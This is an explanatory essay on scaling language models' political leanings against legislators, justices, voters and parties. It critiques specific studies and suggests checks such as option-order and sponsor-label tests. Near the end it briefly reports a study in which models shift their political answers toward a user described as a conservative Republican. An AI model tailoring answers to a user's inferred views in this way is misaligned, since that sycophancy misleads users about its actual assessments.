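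Even if the direction were clear, interpreting the second dimension as civil rights would require separate evidence. That interpretation is traditional because civil rights once divided members within each party. Since the late 1980s, a single dimension has been enough to describe most voting in Congress, so a second explains little about how recent members vote.

In those circumstances, 42 models with similar habits could shape the axis. Suppose most models accept any bill whose summary sounds harmless, while members of the opposition party reject many such bills. The first axis separates the parties and can't represent a habit that doesn't follow party lines, so the program may use the second axis to separate models from members. The models would then sit together outside both parties, whatever their answers on civil rights. A researcher could test this by estimating the bills' parameters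 from members' votes alone, using those parameters to place the models, and checking whether the models still sit outside both parties.

### The line of justices

The Court exercise covers 1,749 cases decided between 2006 and 2026. Aldahoul and colleagues took the justices' votes in 1,398 cases from the Supreme Court Database and in 46 recent cases from Oyez, an online archive of the Court's work. The other 305 are unsigned opinions, summary decisions and orders about which cases to hear, which have no recorded votes by individual justices.

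The prompt began "Pretend you are a U.S. Supreme Court judge ruling on the following case" and asked for "Side A", "Side B" or "Neither". For some cases the options were "Agree" and "Disagree", or "Decision A" and "Decision B". The researchers combined the answers of 40 models with the votes of the 16 justices who served during the period and fitted a one-dimensional Bayesian IRT model. They required Scalia's position to be positive and Ginsburg's to be negative to fix the direction of the scale.

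| Part of the scale | Justices | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative end | Scalia, Thomas, Alito | None |
| Slightly to their left | Roberts, Kennedy | None |
| Closer to the centre | Kavanaugh, Barrett, Gorsuch | GLM 5 Turbo, Qwen 3.5 35B, Nemotron 3 120B, GPT 5.4 Mini |
| Liberal end | Sotomayor, Kagan, Ginsburg, Breyer, Jackson, Souter, Stevens | Calme 3.3 3B, Phi 3.5 Mini and two small Llama models (3.1 8B and 3.2 1B), all beyond Jackson |

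The published figure shows 15 justices and 32 models. It leaves out Sandra Day O'Connor, who took part in only 12 of the cases, and the models that answered "Neither" in more than half of them. By default, the software starts by assuming that all 56 positions come from one normal distribution centred on zero. Because 40 of those positions belong to models, zero on this scale isn't the centre of the Court.

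Most of the justices fall in a familiar order. Souter and Stevens, whom Republican presidents appointed, correctly appear among the liberals. Kennedy, however, comes out to the right of Gorsuch, Barrett and Kavanaugh, which is odd because he was the Court's swing vote and wrote the 2015 decision that established a right to same-sex marriage. He never sat with Barrett or Kavanaugh, so comparing him with them depends on colleagues who served with all three and on the 40 models, which answered cases from both periods. Estimating the justices' positions without the models would show whether the models are responsible for this order.

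The intervals around the Democratic appointees are wider than those around the conservatives. A justice's interval is wide if the justice took part in few cases, like Jackson, who joined in 2022, or if few cases have cutpoints near the justice's position. Aldahoul and colleagues attribute the difference to the liberals losing most close cases, but an IRT model does not use information about which side won.

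Aldahoul and colleagues again calculated rates of agreement, this time with Democratic and Republican appointees. Most models agree with the two groups at similar rates, which the researchers attribute to the many unanimous or nearly unanimous decisions. Suppose half the cases are unanimous and a model agrees with the Court in 70 per cent of them. Suppose also that, in the divided half, it sides with the Democratic appointees 70 per cent of the time and with the Republican appointees 30 per cent of the time. Its overall rates are then 70 and 50 per cent, so including the unanimous cases reduces the gap from 40 points to 20. Calculating agreement on divided cases alone would avoid this.

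### What members know that a description leaves out

Joint scaling assumes that a chatbot votes like a lawmaker at the same point on the scale, even though the chatbot has no party or constituents and is given only a short description of the bill.

Party whips are one reason this assumption may fail. Suppose that, without party pressure, members at −1 and +1 would vote with their own side 73 per cent of the time, which corresponds to a cutpoint of zero and a discrimination of 1. Suppose also that whips raise that rate to 95 per cent. If the members' positions stay at −1 and +1, the program estimates a discrimination of 3, because it can't distinguish pressure from conviction. A model that judges each bill like an unwhipped member at −1 still gives the liberal answer 73 per cent of the time. On the scale built from whipped votes, that rate corresponds to a position of −0.33, so the model looks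 like a moderate.

A member of Congress can also use a bill's sponsor to guess its purpose, for example when the bill comes from the other party's leadership and its title mentions only transparency or fairness. A model that reads a description without the sponsor lacks that clue. Adding the sponsor and party would bring the model's information closer to the member's, but the model might then answer according to the party label instead of the policy. Hill and Huber's survey experiments raised the same difficulty with human respondents. A researcher could collect answers with and without the sponsor and report both positions.

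Models may have far more information about a famous bill than its description includes. Their training text contains many accounts of how the parties voted on the Affordable Care Act, the 2010 health insurance law, but probably little about a minor bill on water rights. An item's discrimination, or how sharply it separates models with different positions, may therefore depend on how much press coverage the bill received, which is a separate matter from how sharply it divided members.

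A model can also misinterpret an old bill because the law has since changed. In 2007 Congress raised the federal minimum wage from $5.15 to $7.25. If the bill's description omits the earlier figure, a model that takes $7.25 to be the current minimum will interpret the bill as making no increase.

The majority party's leaders choose which bills reach the House floor, and this can make a model look moderate if it says yes to most of them. Democrats controlled the House in four of the ten Congresses in the data and Republicans in six. A model that accepts any bill that sounds beneficial would often agree with whichever party controlled the House. Its average position across the ten Congresses would therefore fall between the parties, even if it never took a moderate position on a bill.

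The same habit can distort how the program lines up the Congresses. Members who serve in several Congresses act as bridging actors, and so does every model, since each model answers bills from all ten. Models suit this role because the same version answers every bill, whereas a person's views may change over eighteen years. But for the alignment to be sound, the models' answers must relate to political position in the same way whichever party holds the majority.

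Suppose a yes-saying model lands half a unit to the left of the average member in a Democratic Congress and half a unit to the right in a Republican one. The program has to give the model one position. If models were the only link between the two Congresses, it could move all the members of the Republican Congress one unit to the left. In practice, many members serve under both majorities, which limits how far the program can shift one Congress relative to the other, so it resolves the conflict mostly by putting the model near the middle.

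Researchers can check whether this is happening by reporting each model's share of Yays separately for Democratic and Republican majorities. They can also keep the models from affecting the link by estimating all the bills' parameters from members' votes alone.

### The balance of models and people

The fewer people who answered an item, the more the models can influence its parameters. The table gives the largest possible number of human votes on each kind of item and assumes that every model takes a side.

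| Item | People | Models | Models' share of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| House vote | 435 | 42 | 9% |
| Senate vote | 100 | 42 | 30% |
| Court case with recorded votes | 9 | 40 | 82% |
| Court case without recorded votes | 0 | 40 | 100% |

Over the whole Court dataset, the justices cast at most about 13,000 votes, while the models gave at most about 70,000 answers. "Neither" answers reduce the models' total, but probably not below the justices'. As Jessee showed for citizens and legislators, the larger group can determine what a common scale measures. Here the larger group is the models, whose positions the researcher wants to estimate.

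The 305 cases without recorded votes can't link models to justices, so a comparison with justices would lose nothing by dropping them. They can still affect the result, because the program uses them as evidence of which models answer alike when it estimates the models' positions.

In divided cases the justices' votes follow a strong pattern. If the models' answers follow none, the justices' pattern can determine what the scale measures, even though the models outnumber the justices. The mostly familiar order of the justices suggests that this happened. But answers without a pattern would still lower the estimated discriminations. The program would then have to spread the justices further apart to account for how reliably they vote in blocs, which would make the models look more tightly bunched in comparison.

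Martin and Quinn dropped unanimous cases, but adding models brings them back into the estimation. If 30 models agree with a unanimous Court and ten disagree, the program has 39 answers on one side and ten on the other. One way to fit this pattern is to put the cutpoint to the left of every justice and the ten dissenting models to the left of the cutpoint.

A model that often disagrees with a unanimous Court could therefore be placed beyond the most liberal justice, even though no liberal justice voted as it did in those cases. Its answers in divided cases would help determine which end of the scale it fell beyond. The four models to the left of Jackson are all small, so they may have misunderstood many of the disputes. Aldahoul and colleagues don't report positions based only on divided cases, which would be the most direct check.

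If a researcher instead estimates the case parameters from the justices alone, at most nine votes determine each case's cutpoint and discrimination. The resulting uncertainty is large, and the models' intervals should include it.

### Moderate, or unable to tell the sides apart

Aldahoul and colleagues observe that the ideological direction of a bill or case is "rarely obvious from the text". They describe the models' votes as essentially split 50/50 between the position of most Democrats and that of most Republicans. The median variances they report imply a split of about 55 to 45 on cases but 79 to 21 on bills, so the description is much more accurate for the Court than for Congress.

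If a model can't tell which side of a bill is liberal, its answers depend only weakly on whatever political lean it has. On a scale where every bill has its cutpoint at zero and a discrimination of 3, a Democrat at −1 gives the liberal answer 95 per cent of the time. If a model votes exactly like this Democrat on the 40 per cent of bills whose direction it recognises, and in effect answers at random on the rest, it gives the liberal answer 68 per cent of the time and the program places it at −0.25. With 1,221 bills the standard error is only 0.02, so the model appears to be a moderate whose position has been measured precisely.

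Real bills have different cutpoints, so the two cases can in principle be distinguished. An actor who really is at −0.25 would almost always give the liberal answer on a bill that only the far right supports. The model in the example would often give the conservative answer even on that bill, because it answers at random whenever it doesn't recognise the bill's direction.

Aldahoul and colleagues think it more likely that the averages are moderate because models take strongly partisan positions on different issues, which cancel out. Their evidence is an issue-by-issue analysis of survey questions, and they don't report a similar breakdown for bills or cases. If this is also true of votes in Congress, a model should side consistently with Democrats on some subjects and with Republicans on others. Its votes should be divided even within each subject if the texts are the problem instead.

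Some of the paper's evidence counts against pure guesswork. Aldahoul and colleagues found that an older set of 31 models mostly gave the same answers to court cases when the order of the options changed, with Fleiss' κ between 0.73 and 0.99. Agreement would have been much lower if the models had picked options by their place in the list. However, changing the order in which a prompt lists "Side A" and "Side B" doesn't change which party is Side A, so a model that tends to pick the label "Side A" would still pass this check. Detecting that bias would require swapping the parties' labels in the case description.

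The models' order is also partly the same in both exercises. GLM 5 Turbo and Qwen 3.5 35B are at the conservative end of the models' range in both, and Llama 3.2 1B and Calme 3.3 3B are at the liberal end. This suggests that the scales capture some consistent difference between the models, although it could be a difference in how well they understand bills and cases. The order changes when the same models answer survey questions, as described in a later section.

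Aldahoul and colleagues defend the placements as positions the models take when assigned a role. The influence of party whips and agendas on senators' votes does not undermine that claim, but it is a reason not to treat the distance between a model and a senator as a difference in policy views. The defence also depends on how much the role instruction affects the placements, and Aldahoul and colleagues tested alternative role instructions only on survey questions.

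No model falls at the conservative end of the Court, but this is weaker evidence of a liberal lean than it appears. If the models' answers depend only weakly on ideology, even a conservative model would be placed near the centre, to the left of Roberts. The same effect would normally keep models away from the liberal end too, so it doesn't explain why four of them are to the left of Jackson. The evidence for a liberal lean would be much stronger if those four stayed there after the researchers removed the unanimous cases and estimated the case parameters from the justices alone.

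## Placing models among voters with survey questions

Survey questions link models to voters more directly than bills and cases link models to legislators and justices. A researcher can give a model the same questions and answer choices that respondents saw, without writing a summary.

The wording still needs checking because the prompts and examples don't match. Aldahoul and colleagues' voter prompt offers "Support" and "Oppose", or "Agree" and "Disagree" for some questions, but the examples in their supplement are questions like "Should the government ban assault rifles?" with Yes or No as the answers. Different answer labels can change a model's answers, so a study that relies on identical wording should print the exact prompt next to the original question.

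### Where the models fall

Aldahoul and colleagues chose 46 policy questions from the 2022 Cooperative Election Study (CES), which has 60,000 respondents. The questions cover abortion, climate, government spending, gun control, healthcare, immigration, policing and a few other subjects. They put the answers of 41 models in the same table as the respondents' answers and used principal components analysis to reduce the table to one dimension.

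On the resulting scale, strong Democrats average about −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model has a negative score, which puts it on the Democratic side. GPT 4o, GLM 5 Turbo, Nemotron 3 120B and Gemma 27B are well to the left of the average strong Democrat. The most conservative models, Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Phi 3.5 MoE, are slightly to the right of the average weak Democrat and to the left of the average woman in the survey.

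The models gave fewer than 1,900 answers, against up to 2.76 million from respondents, so they can't have distorted this scale much.

The order of the models differs from their order in the earlier exercises. GLM 5 Turbo was among the most conservative models on both the Congress and the Court scales, but here it is among the most liberal. Phi 3.5 MoE was among the most liberal on the Congress scale and is now among the most conservative. A ranking of models from one set of items therefore can't be used in place of a ranking from another.

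### What a single component leaves out

The first component explains 32 per cent of the variation in answers. If all questions have the same variance, this share is the average squared correlation between the questions and the component, so a typical question correlates with it at about 0.57.

The other 68 per cent includes noise in the yes/no answers, which a component can't explain, so it isn't all ideology that the scale misses. If a single ideal point drove all of each person's answers to 46 questions, and each question divided the public in half and had a discrimination of 1.5, the first component would still explain only about 30 per cent. The figure of 32 per cent is therefore compatible with an electorate that has one dimension or several.

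For models, scores on separate issues are more informative than the overall position. Aldahoul and colleagues calculated these scores on scales where 0 is the average strong Democrat and 1 is the average strong Republican. Llama 3.1 70B's overall position is about −2.7, or roughly 0.04 when converted to these units. It scores −0.24 on government spending, 0.60 on abortion and 0.94 on immigration. It therefore answers immigration questions almost like the average strong Republican, even though its overall position is close to that of the average strong Democrat.

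### Issue by issue

About half of the models' positions on individual issues are to the left of the average strong Democrat, and about 3 per cent are to the right of the average strong Republican. The table breaks these figures down for 2022, using the scores Aldahoul and colleagues published for 39 models. They left out four others because of refusals, instability or a bias towards one place in the list of options.

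| Issue | Median voter | Median model | Models left of the average strong Democrat | Models right of the average strong Republican |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government spending | 0.25 | −0.24 | 36 | 0 |
| Healthcare | 0.39 | −0.21 | 35 | 0 |
| Climate | 0.14 | −0.02 | 32 | 0 |
| Executive orders | 0.17 | −0.15 | 26 | 0 |
| Abortion | 0.26 | 0.23 | 17 | 3 |
| Policing | 0.43 | 0.12 | 16 | 3 |
| Gun control | 0.33 | 0.36 | 4 | 5 |
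| Immigration | 0.44 | 0.00 | 2 | 1 |

The models lean strongly left on spending and healthcare but not on gun control, where the median model is slightly to the right of the median voter. On abortion, the median model and the median voter are almost level, but the models disagree widely with one another. In the 2024 edition, 18 models all score 0.72 on a set of gun and policing questions where the median voter scores 0.08.

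A healthcare score to the left of the average strong Democrat is less extreme than it sounds. Healthcare has only four questions, and 32 of the 39 models have exactly the same score, −0.21, probably because they gave the liberal answer to all four. If strong Democrats give the liberal answer 85 per cent of the time and strong Republicans 30 per cent, four liberal answers score −0.27 on a simple count. At those rates, at least half of strong Democrats would typically give all four liberal answers too. The scale also extends further to the right, since four conservative answers would score 1.55 in the same example.

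With few questions, each answer also changes a score by a large amount. The immigration scores cluster near −0.46, 0, 0.5 and 0.94, which suggests that each conservative answer to the four immigration questions adds about half the distance between the parties. Twenty models score 0.00, and one more conservative answer would move any of them about halfway to the average strong Republican.

Some of GLM 5 Turbo's scores are hard to believe. It scored −1.23 on spending in 2022, far below the −0.24 that most models share. On cultural issues in 2024 it scored 4.41, which is to the right of the average strong Republican by more than three times the distance between the parties. When the researchers reworded the voter prompt, this model took a side on only 19 per cent of the questions. Principal components analysis requires a value for every answer, so these scores may reflect the values used to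 fill in missing answers. Its place among the most liberal models overall is doubtful for the same reason.

### Whether later training produces the lean

To find out at which stage of training the lean appears, Aldahoul and colleagues gave the survey to the base and instruct versions of three models. Each version answered every question ten times, five times with the options in each order. The researchers used its most frequent answer to each question to place it on a scale estimated from the human respondents alone.

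| | Falcon 3 | Llama 3.1 70B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift to the left from base to instruct, 2022 | 2.9 | 1.0 | 3.4 |
| Shift to the left, 2024 | 2.4 | 1.6 | 3.0 |
| Conservative answers by the base model, 2022 | 37% | 26% | 46% |
| Conservative answers by the instruct model, 2022 | 20% | 17% | 20% |
| Questions the base model answered, of 46 | 41 | 46 | 45 |

In 2022 the three instruct models all score about −2.75, near the strong Democrats' average of −3.06. The base models are within about a point of respondents who identify with neither party, except for Llama, which is already at −1.73 in 2022. Aldahoul and colleagues conclude that later training introduces or substantially amplifies the lean. In the title of their figure, they make the stronger claim that the lean comes from instruction tuning and not from the first stage of training.

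A score near the centre doesn't show that a base model has a centrist position, because random answers can produce the same score. Coin flips on 41 to 46 questions would usually produce between 35 and 65 per cent conservative answers. The base versions of Falcon and Qwen are in that range, and only Llama's is clearly outside it.

Each base model gave the same answer in both option orders on more than 85 per cent of questions, so the answers weren't random. But a model that wrote "Oppose" whatever the question said would give the same answer in both orders every time. *Leveraging In-Context Learning for Political Bias Testing of LLMs* (2025) raises this problem about a base model that favours "no", noting that one can argue this habit isn't comparable with the leaning of a model that responds to the content of the questions. *Probable but Not Valid* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models'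 survey answers move towards an even split when corrected for option order and labels.

Better comprehension alone could produce a shift as large as Falcon's in the table, from 37 to 20 per cent conservative answers. A base model that gives the liberal answer 80 per cent of the time on the 40 per cent of questions it can interpret, and splits evenly on the rest, would give 38 per cent conservative answers overall. If later training only taught it to interpret the remaining questions, that share would fall to 20 per cent.

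*Only a Little to the Left* (2025) also found that base models scored around zero and instruct models scored significantly further left. This usefully replicates the shift but doesn't settle its cause, because uninformative answers would also produce a score around zero.

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) sampled documents from the training datasets behind three families of open models and used other language models to classify each as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones in every dataset, by factors of 1.66 to 2.55 in the data for the first stage of training and by factors of 4.46 and 6.28 in two datasets for later training.

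They then measured the models' own stances with 239 policy statements from European voting advice questionnaires. Each statement had six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, and the models answered it 2,160 times across wordings, prompts and repetitions. This design suits base models because reversed wordings cancel out a preference for one label and repetition can reveal a weak tendency. Across eight policy issues, stances in the training data correlated with the models' stances at 0.88, and most base models already showed this correlation.

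A correlation doesn't measure the strength of a lean. If the training data have stances of 0.3, 0.6 and 0.9 on three issues and a base model has 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the correlation is perfect although the model's stances are only a third as strong. The findings of Ceron and colleagues and of Aldahoul and colleagues are therefore compatible. The first stage of training may set the direction on each issue, and later training may make models express it more reliably. The more lopsided datasets used for later training could also add their own lean.

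A researcher could check whether the base model understands the survey questions by asking it non-political questions in the same format, with answers that hardly anyone disputes. If it gets many of these wrong, its political answers can't show that it was neutral.

### Which voter the model imitates

The prompt "Pretend you are a U.S. voter" doesn't specify which voter, so a model may predict what a typical American would answer. At temperature 0, it would then give the majority answer to every question, which can put it far from the average voter.

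For example, suppose the public favours the liberal answer by 60 to 40 on 38 of the 46 questions and the conservative answer by 60 to 40 on the other eight. The average voter gives conservative answers to 43 per cent of the questions. A model that always predicts the majority answer does so for only 17 per cent, the same share as the instruct version of Llama, and looks like a committed Democrat. The survey data are public, so anyone can add a row of majority answers to the table and compare it with the models. Aldahoul and colleagues do not report such a row, but they found that most answers stayed the same when they dropped the voter role, which is evidence that imitation is not the whole explanation.

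Models can imitate respondents accurately more easily if they were trained on a survey's published results. Both editions of the survey were public before the researchers questioned the models, and training texts may include the questionnaires, tables of results or news reports about them. Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė (2026), in *Plausible but Not Valid*, tested 37 models for word-for-word recall of a Lithuanian workplace questionnaire. Recall was at most 4.7 per cent and unrelated to how closely a model's answers resembled those of employees. This is only mildly reassuring, because a small Lithuanian survey has had far less publicity than the CES. A better test would use new questions, written after the models' training ended and put to fresh respondents.

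The prompt also has no "don't know" option. People without an opinion often pick an answer nearly at random, which pulls their scores towards the centre over 46 questions. But a model at temperature 0 looks strongly partisan if its slight preferences mostly favour the same side.

### Whether the questions work alike for people and models

Joint scaling assumes that each question works the same way for people and models, but the issue scores give reason to doubt this. Most models are close to strong Democrats overall, so their scores should be near 0 on every issue. The median model instead scores 0.36 on gun control and −0.24 on spending. Individual voters also have uneven views, but when many models deviate in the same direction, researchers call it differential item functioning (DIF).

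Aldahoul and colleagues interpret the uneven scores as partisan positions that offset one another. If they are right, a single overall distance between a model and a voter has no clear meaning, because it depends on how many gun and spending questions the survey happens to include.

An IRT model makes it easier than principal components analysis does to test the assumption that the questions work the same way for language models as for survey respondents. *Correcting Bias When Using Latent Regressors* (2025) uses 30 policy questions from the 2016 edition of the survey to estimate respondents' ideal points together with parameters for each question. A researcher could hold such parameters fixed and check for which questions they predict language models' answers badly. Aldahoul and colleagues fit a two-parameter model to respondents and language models together, but they used it to measure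 how precisely the answers determine each position, not to test this assumption.

Such a test would have limited power, because 41 models are a small sample and related models tend to answer alike. All of them are also on the same side of the scale, so it is hard to estimate how sharply a question would separate liberal models from conservative ones. *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?* (2025) applies an IRT model with DIF checks to political questions, but it compares model families with one another rather than with people.

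Most direct comparisons come from psychology, where researchers call the required property measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that researchers must test for it before treating a model's score as equivalent to a person's. The evidence so far is discouraging. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes an experiment by Dorner and colleagues (2023), who gave three models a standard personality questionnaire. The models tended to agree both with statements and with their opposites, by up to 1.5 points on the answer scale, and their answers did not group into five traits as human answers do. Ordinary reliability statistics looked good despite both problems.

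Lukauskas and Šarkauskaitė found similar problems in a larger comparison, in which 37 models answered as individual employees from a sample of 263. The models reproduced the direction of many relationships between attitudes, but their answers were too coherent and too similar. Within a single questionnaire, the models' answers had a standard deviation of 0.79, compared with 1.19 for people. For 10 of the models, the questions on a work engagement scale grouped together in a pattern that matched the human one no better than chance.

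*Can Large Language Model-Generated Responses Support Assessment Development?* (2026) estimates its scale from human answers and then compares models on it, so the models' answers don't affect the questions' parameters. But the paper states that it has not established invariance between humans and models, and fixing the parameters can't establish it.

Treating language models as one group is also a simplification. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) compared four models that imitated people from the same demographic descriptions. Between any two models, 16 to 22 of the 44 questions on a personality test differed significantly in how strongly they were related to the trait they were meant to measure. If political questions differ in the same way, parameters that fit the average model could still misplace most individual models, so a researcher should check the fit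 for each model separately.

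## Placing models among parties with parliamentary motions and expert ratings

In many European parliaments, members of a party nearly always vote together, and political scientists have rated the parties on fixed scales. Researchers can use the parties' votes and ratings to find a rule for estimating ratings from votes, then apply it to a chatbot's votes on the same motions. Because the scales are defined in advance, researchers don't have to work out what a second dimension represents afterwards, as they do with the map of Congress.

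Chen and colleagues, in *Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records*, did this for three countries.

| Parliament | Years | Motions | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 2022–2024 | 2,701 | 15 |
| Norway | 2018–2024 | 10,584 | 9 |
| Spain | 2016–2025 | 2,480 | 10 |

The ratings come from the Chapel Hill Expert Survey, in which political scientists place European parties on scales from 0 to 10. One scale runs from economic left to economic right. The other, called GAL-TAN, runs from green, alternative and libertarian to traditional, authoritarian and nationalist, and covers subjects such as immigration and civil liberties.

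The prompt assigned no role and instructed the model to vote for or against a motion. It included only the clauses that propose an action, because the preambles often contain persuasive language. The models were already old when the paper appeared in January 2026. Most had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the two from OpenAI were GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o mini. The results are therefore more useful for judging the method than for describing current chatbots.

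### From votes to ratings

Chen and colleagues fitted the mapping with partial least squares, a regression method that can handle far more columns than rows. The example below shows the simplest version, with one axis and one weighted sum of votes, for four invented parties and four motions. A vote for a motion counts as 1 and a vote against as −1.

| | Expert rating | Motion 1 | Motion 2 | Motion 3 | Motion 4 | Weighted sum | Predicted rating |
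|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Party A | 1 | For | For | Against | Against | −40 | 1.2 |
| Party B | 3 | For | Against | Against | Against | −24 | 2.7 |
| Party C | 7 | Against | Against | Against | For | 24 | 7.3 |
| Party D | 9 | Against | Against | For | For | 40 | 8.8 |
| Chatbot 1 | none | For | For | Against | For | −16 | 3.5 |
| Chatbot 2 | none | For | For | For | For | 0 | 5.0 |

1. Subtract the parties' average rating, 5, from each party's rating. This gives −4, −2, 2 and 4.
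2. For each motion, multiply every party's vote by that party's number from step 1 and add up the results. The totals, −12, −8, 8 and 12, are the motions' weights. A positive weight means that support for the motion goes with a traditional position.
3. Multiply each party's votes by the weights and add them up to get its weighted sum.
4. Fit a straight line that predicts the ratings from the weighted sums. Here it is 5 + 0.096 × the weighted sum.
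5. Apply the same weights and the same line to the chatbot's votes.

Chatbots aren't used in the first four steps, so they can't distort this scale as they may have distorted the Supreme Court one. Principal components analysis, by contrast, would not use the expert ratings.

Chen and colleagues tested the mapping by leaving out one party at a time, fitting the mapping to the others and predicting the missing party's ratings. They report that predictions from votes explained 81 to 97 per cent of the variance in the ratings. If the ratings have a standard deviation of 3 points, the typical error is about 1.3 points at 81 per cent and 0.5 at 97 per cent, which is small enough to tell a green party from a nationalist one.

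### A voter unlike any party

The leave-one-out test shows that the mapping works for another party, but a chatbot faces none of the pressures that shape how parties vote.

With thousands of motions and about a dozen parties, countless sets of weights would reproduce the ratings equally well. In the Dutch data, at most 14 parties have ratings, since one party, JA21, was too new for the survey. Fourteen parties can differ in at most 13 independent directions, and partial least squares builds its weights only from those differences. Any part of a chatbot's voting record that resembles no combination of these differences has no effect on its predicted rating. Votes decided by coin flips vary evenly across all 2,701 possible directions, so only about half of one per cent of their variation falls within the 13 that can affect the rating.

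Chen and colleagues also tried ridge regression, another method for data of this shape, and got very similar placements. This is weak support, because ridge regression builds its weights from the same party differences. A more useful check would calculate how much of each chatbot's voting record those differences can reproduce and compare that with the figure for a party left out of the fit.

There is evidence that even human voters don't fit the parties' axes well. *Spatial Models in Voting Advice Applications* (Otjes and Louwerse, 2014) discusses an analysis of users' answers on Kieskompas, a Dutch website that matches voters with parties on a two-axis map. The analysts expected the answers to form four factors, two economic and two cultural, but found six, only one of which was purely economic. If Dutch voters mix issues in ways that their parties don't, a chatbot may as well.

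### The Dutch discrepancy

The Dutch placements are hard to reconcile with the votes they are based on. The models agreed most with the SP, the PvdD, GL-PvdA and DENK, which Chen and colleagues describe as left-progressive parties. On the GAL-TAN axis, GL-PvdA and the PvdD score about 1 to 2, as do the liberal parties Volt and D66, but the models score about 5 to 6, near the Christian parties CDA and ChristenUnie.

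DENK is near the models on this axis, which explains a small part of the puzzle. The rest may result from how the projection treats disagreement. In the example, Chatbot 1 votes with Party A on three of the four motions, more than with any other party. Yet its predicted rating is 3.5, on the far side of Party B, because the one motion on which it disagreed with Party A has a large weight.

Random deviations have a predictable effect. Suppose a chatbot votes with a party on a share *a* of the motions, and its deviations are unrelated to the motions' weights. Let p be the party's predicted rating and m the rating that a row of coin flips would get on average. The chatbot's expected rating is

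m + (2a − 1)(p − m)

Every unexplained deviation from the party moves the chatbot towards m. If m is 5 and the party is at 1.5, a chatbot that agrees with the party 90 per cent of the time is placed at 2.2, one that agrees 75 per cent of the time at 3.25, and one that agrees 60 per cent of the time at 4.3.

This can happen even when overall agreement is high, because the benchmark includes unanimous motions, which inflate agreement rates as unanimous cases do for the Supreme Court. If half the motions were unanimous and the last chatbot voted with the parties on all of them, its agreement would rise from 60 to 80 per cent. Its position would still be 4.3, because unanimous motions have a weight of zero.

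Random deviations alone can't move a chatbot past m, so if the Dutch models are at 5 to 6, either m is also in that range or the models took the traditional side on some motions that carry a lot of cultural weight. Applying the fitted mapping to rows of random votes would give m, and listing the motions that moved the models furthest from the progressive parties would test the other explanation. Until someone does this, it is doubtful that the Dutch map shows the models to be moderate on cultural issues.

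On the Spanish map, the models form a nearly straight diagonal line. The formula predicts such a line if the models follow roughly the same party pattern with different amounts of noise. It can also form if Spanish parties on the economic right are the traditional ones too, because the two axes then have similar weights and almost any voting record will land near the diagonal. In either case, the map gives little reason to treat the models' economic and cultural positions as two separate findings.

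Newer models and a different method produce a similar gap. Barmettler (2026), in *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, built a map from the answers of 184 Swiss members of parliament to 67 policy questions and projected 66 models onto it. The models generally agreed most with the left-wing Social Democrats and Greens, although many agreed most with the Green Liberals. On the map, however, their average position was closest to the Green Liberals and Die Mitte, a centre party. A shortage of reference points is a less likely cause of this gap, because the map is based on 184 politicians.

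Stretching the models' positions is one way to correct for the pull. Political scientists who score texts with the program Wordscores have met the same problem, because new texts get scores with the wrong spread when the program learns from a few reference texts. A guide to *Wordscores* describes one correction that rescales the variance of the new scores and another that stretches them to match the extremes of the reference texts. Benoit and Laver, in *Compared to what?*, discuss the objection that the variance correction depends on which new texts the researcher includes. Stretching has a worse drawback for chatbots, because it would move a consistent centrist outwards by the same rule as a noisy progressive.

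### Changing only the sponsor

In a second experiment, Chen and colleagues kept each motion's text and added the name of a party that had supposedly proposed it. They went through every party in the parliament, so each Dutch motion appeared with 15 different sponsors. For each model and party they calculated an Entity Bias Index:

EBI = 100 × average of (vote with the party named − vote with no party named)

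where a vote for the motion is 1 and a vote against is 0. An index of −10 means that naming the party lowered the model's support by ten percentage points.

Most models became less likely to support a motion when the prompt attributed it to a party on the right. This happened with the VVD, SGP, PVV and FvD in the Netherlands, with Høyre and the Progress Party in Norway, and with the PP and Vox in Spain. GPT-4o mini showed the effect strongly in all three countries. Increases in support were generally smaller and less tied to ideology. Llama 2 7B's support increased whichever party the prompt named, most of all in Spain.

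If a model supports 80 per cent of motions without a sponsor, adding a party's name can raise that by at most 20 points but lower it by up to 80. This could make negative effects look larger than positive ones overall, but it doesn't explain why the negative effects are concentrated on right-wing parties.

A researcher therefore changes the placement by deciding whether to show the sponsor. Since right-wing parties mostly propose right-wing motions, naming the true sponsor would tend to reduce the model's support for those motions and move its placement further left. Hiding the sponsor avoids this shift, but the parties knew who had proposed each motion when they voted. The experiment doesn't measure the shift from showing true sponsors, because nearly all its labels were false and a model may react to an unlikely pairing, such as a nationalist party proposing more money for asylum seekers.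 Measuring it would require comparing the model's responses with and without the true sponsor, as for bills in Congress.

A model's information about a party may also be out of date. *Sánchez, Feijóo, or Abascal?* (2026) attributed the same messages to three Spanish party leaders and asked a model to judge the messages as different groups of citizens would. Each group's ranking of the leaders matched Spanish polls up to June 2024, when the model's training data ends. From 2025, the match weakened among respondents on the right.

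A conservative label on a motion's sponsor reduced models' support for the motion, but a conservative label on the user moved their answers to the right. In *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026), models usually gave answers closer to those of Democrats than of Republicans. When the prompt introduced the user as a conservative Republican, the share of questions on which they were closer to Democrats fell by 28 to 62 percentage points. A prompt that names a party should make clear whether the label describes the user or the sponsor.

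### Statements from voting advice websites

Voting advice websites offer a shorter set of shared items. Voters respond to a few dozen policy statements and see which parties gave similar responses. For Germany's Wahl-O-Mat, parties officially answer 38 statements with agree, disagree or neutral. *GermanPartiesQA* (2024) turned the statements and answers into a benchmark for language models. Unlike a vote in parliament, an official answer isn't part of a coalition bargain, though a party may tailor it to attract voters.

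The Wahl-O-Mat matches users to parties without a spatial model. A user scores two points for giving the same answer as a party, one point if only one of them is neutral, and none for opposite answers. Statements that the user marks as important count double, and skipped statements are not counted. *Rechenmodell des Wahl-O-Mat* (2014), published by bpb, the federal agency that runs the site, gives an example in which 44 out of 78 possible points make a match of 56.4 per cent.

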